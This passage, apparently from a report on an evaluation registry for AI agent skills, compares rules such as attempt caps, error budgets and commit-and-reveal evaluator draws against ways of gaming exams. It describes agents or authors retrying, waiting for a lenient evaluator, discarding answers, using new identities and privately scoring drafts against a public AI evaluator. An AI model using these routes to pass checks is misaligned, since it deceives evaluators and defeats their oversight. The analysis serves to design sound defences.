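An abandoned exam must use up an attempt. Otherwise an author or a friendly examiner could stop whenever an exam started badly and begin again with the same error rate. In this registry, every published commitment counts as an attempt, even if no result follows, so abandoning an exam can only reduce the author's chances. If an exam fails for technical reasons, the examiner can rerun it with the same seed, as Chettupalli and Dingari did when a missing folder stopped some of their runs before the first task.

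### How the rules fare against each route

The table compares each rule on its own with the four ways of asking again, assuming that the organiser knows about every attempt.

| Rule | Retry | Appeal | Choice of timing | Discarding answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same evaluator for every retry | Removes the gain from leniency but not from noise | Turns the appeal into a retry with the same evaluator | No effect on the first submission | Removes the gain from leniency but not from noise |
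| Count every answer | Leaves a small gain if the agent chooses when to stop | Leaves a small gain if only losers appeal | No effect | Stops it |
| Cap on attempts | Limits the gain | Limits the gain if appeals count as attempts | No effect | Limits how many answers the agent can drop |
| Higher pass mark | Deters weak work if retries are costly | Deters weak appeals if they are costly | Makes passing harder but leaves the advantage | Works only if collecting answers is costly |
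| Error budget | Limits the chance that bad work ever passes | Same, if appeals count as attempts | No effect if the agent knows who is next | Same, if dropped answers count as attempts |
| Commit-and-reveal draw | No limit on further draws | No limit on further draws | Stops it, because the draw follows the submission | Shows that an answer is missing |

Only the commit-and-reveal draw stops an agent from waiting for a favorable evaluator, but it doesn't limit the number of draws, so an organiser also needs at least one of the other rules. A committed draw, a complete log and an error budget together cover all four routes and let honest agents try again.

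### What the rules leave open

New identities can defeat any per-agent limit. Under the budget above, a useless skill submitted under 20 unconnected names would get 20 first attempts, each with up to a 2.2% chance of passing, for a combined chance of up to 36%. The Alabama lawyers in the *Ladinsky* case likewise refiled with new plaintiffs. Chettupalli and Dingari suggest checking identities or requiring a deposit, but neither is part of their statistical guarantee.

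Private attempts are harder to count. If the evaluator is a publicly available AI model, an agent can score a hundred drafts privately and submit only the best, and the official log will show one attempt. Replaying an agent can reveal selection that the agent did, but not what its owner did beforehand. Assigning a new random evaluator limits the benefit, because the draft loses any advantage that was specific to the first evaluator's scoring. So returning work to the same evaluator protects against visible retries but makes private attempts more useful.

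Someone also has to decide what counts as the same submission. Chettupalli and Dingari suggest linking skills by author, type of task and similarity, and call this a policy choice that statistics can't settle. If the definition is too narrow, an author can get a new budget by changing a few words. If it is too broad, an author with a new idea has to meet the strict error rates left by earlier failures. Once their registry admits a skill, it tests later versions against the admitted one, so a trivial edit can't pass on the original's merits.

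Finally, strict rules sometimes reject work that deserves to pass. In one live test, Chettupalli and Dingari wrote a mathematics skill with bad shortcuts that they expected to hurt performance. It lowered Claude Haiku 5.5's pass rate by 31 points but raised Nemotron 3.5 Super VL's by 5.7 points. Without the skill, Nemotron often reasoned for so long that it ran out of space to answer, and the shortcuts prevented this. The skill still had not passed when the exam reached its limit of 600 tasks. If the measured benefit was real, such a skill would pass an exam this strict only 18% of the time within 600 tasks, but 81% of the time within 2,000. A longer exam would therefore help this skill more than a second attempt, which would discard the evidence from the first 600 tasks and apply a stricter standard.
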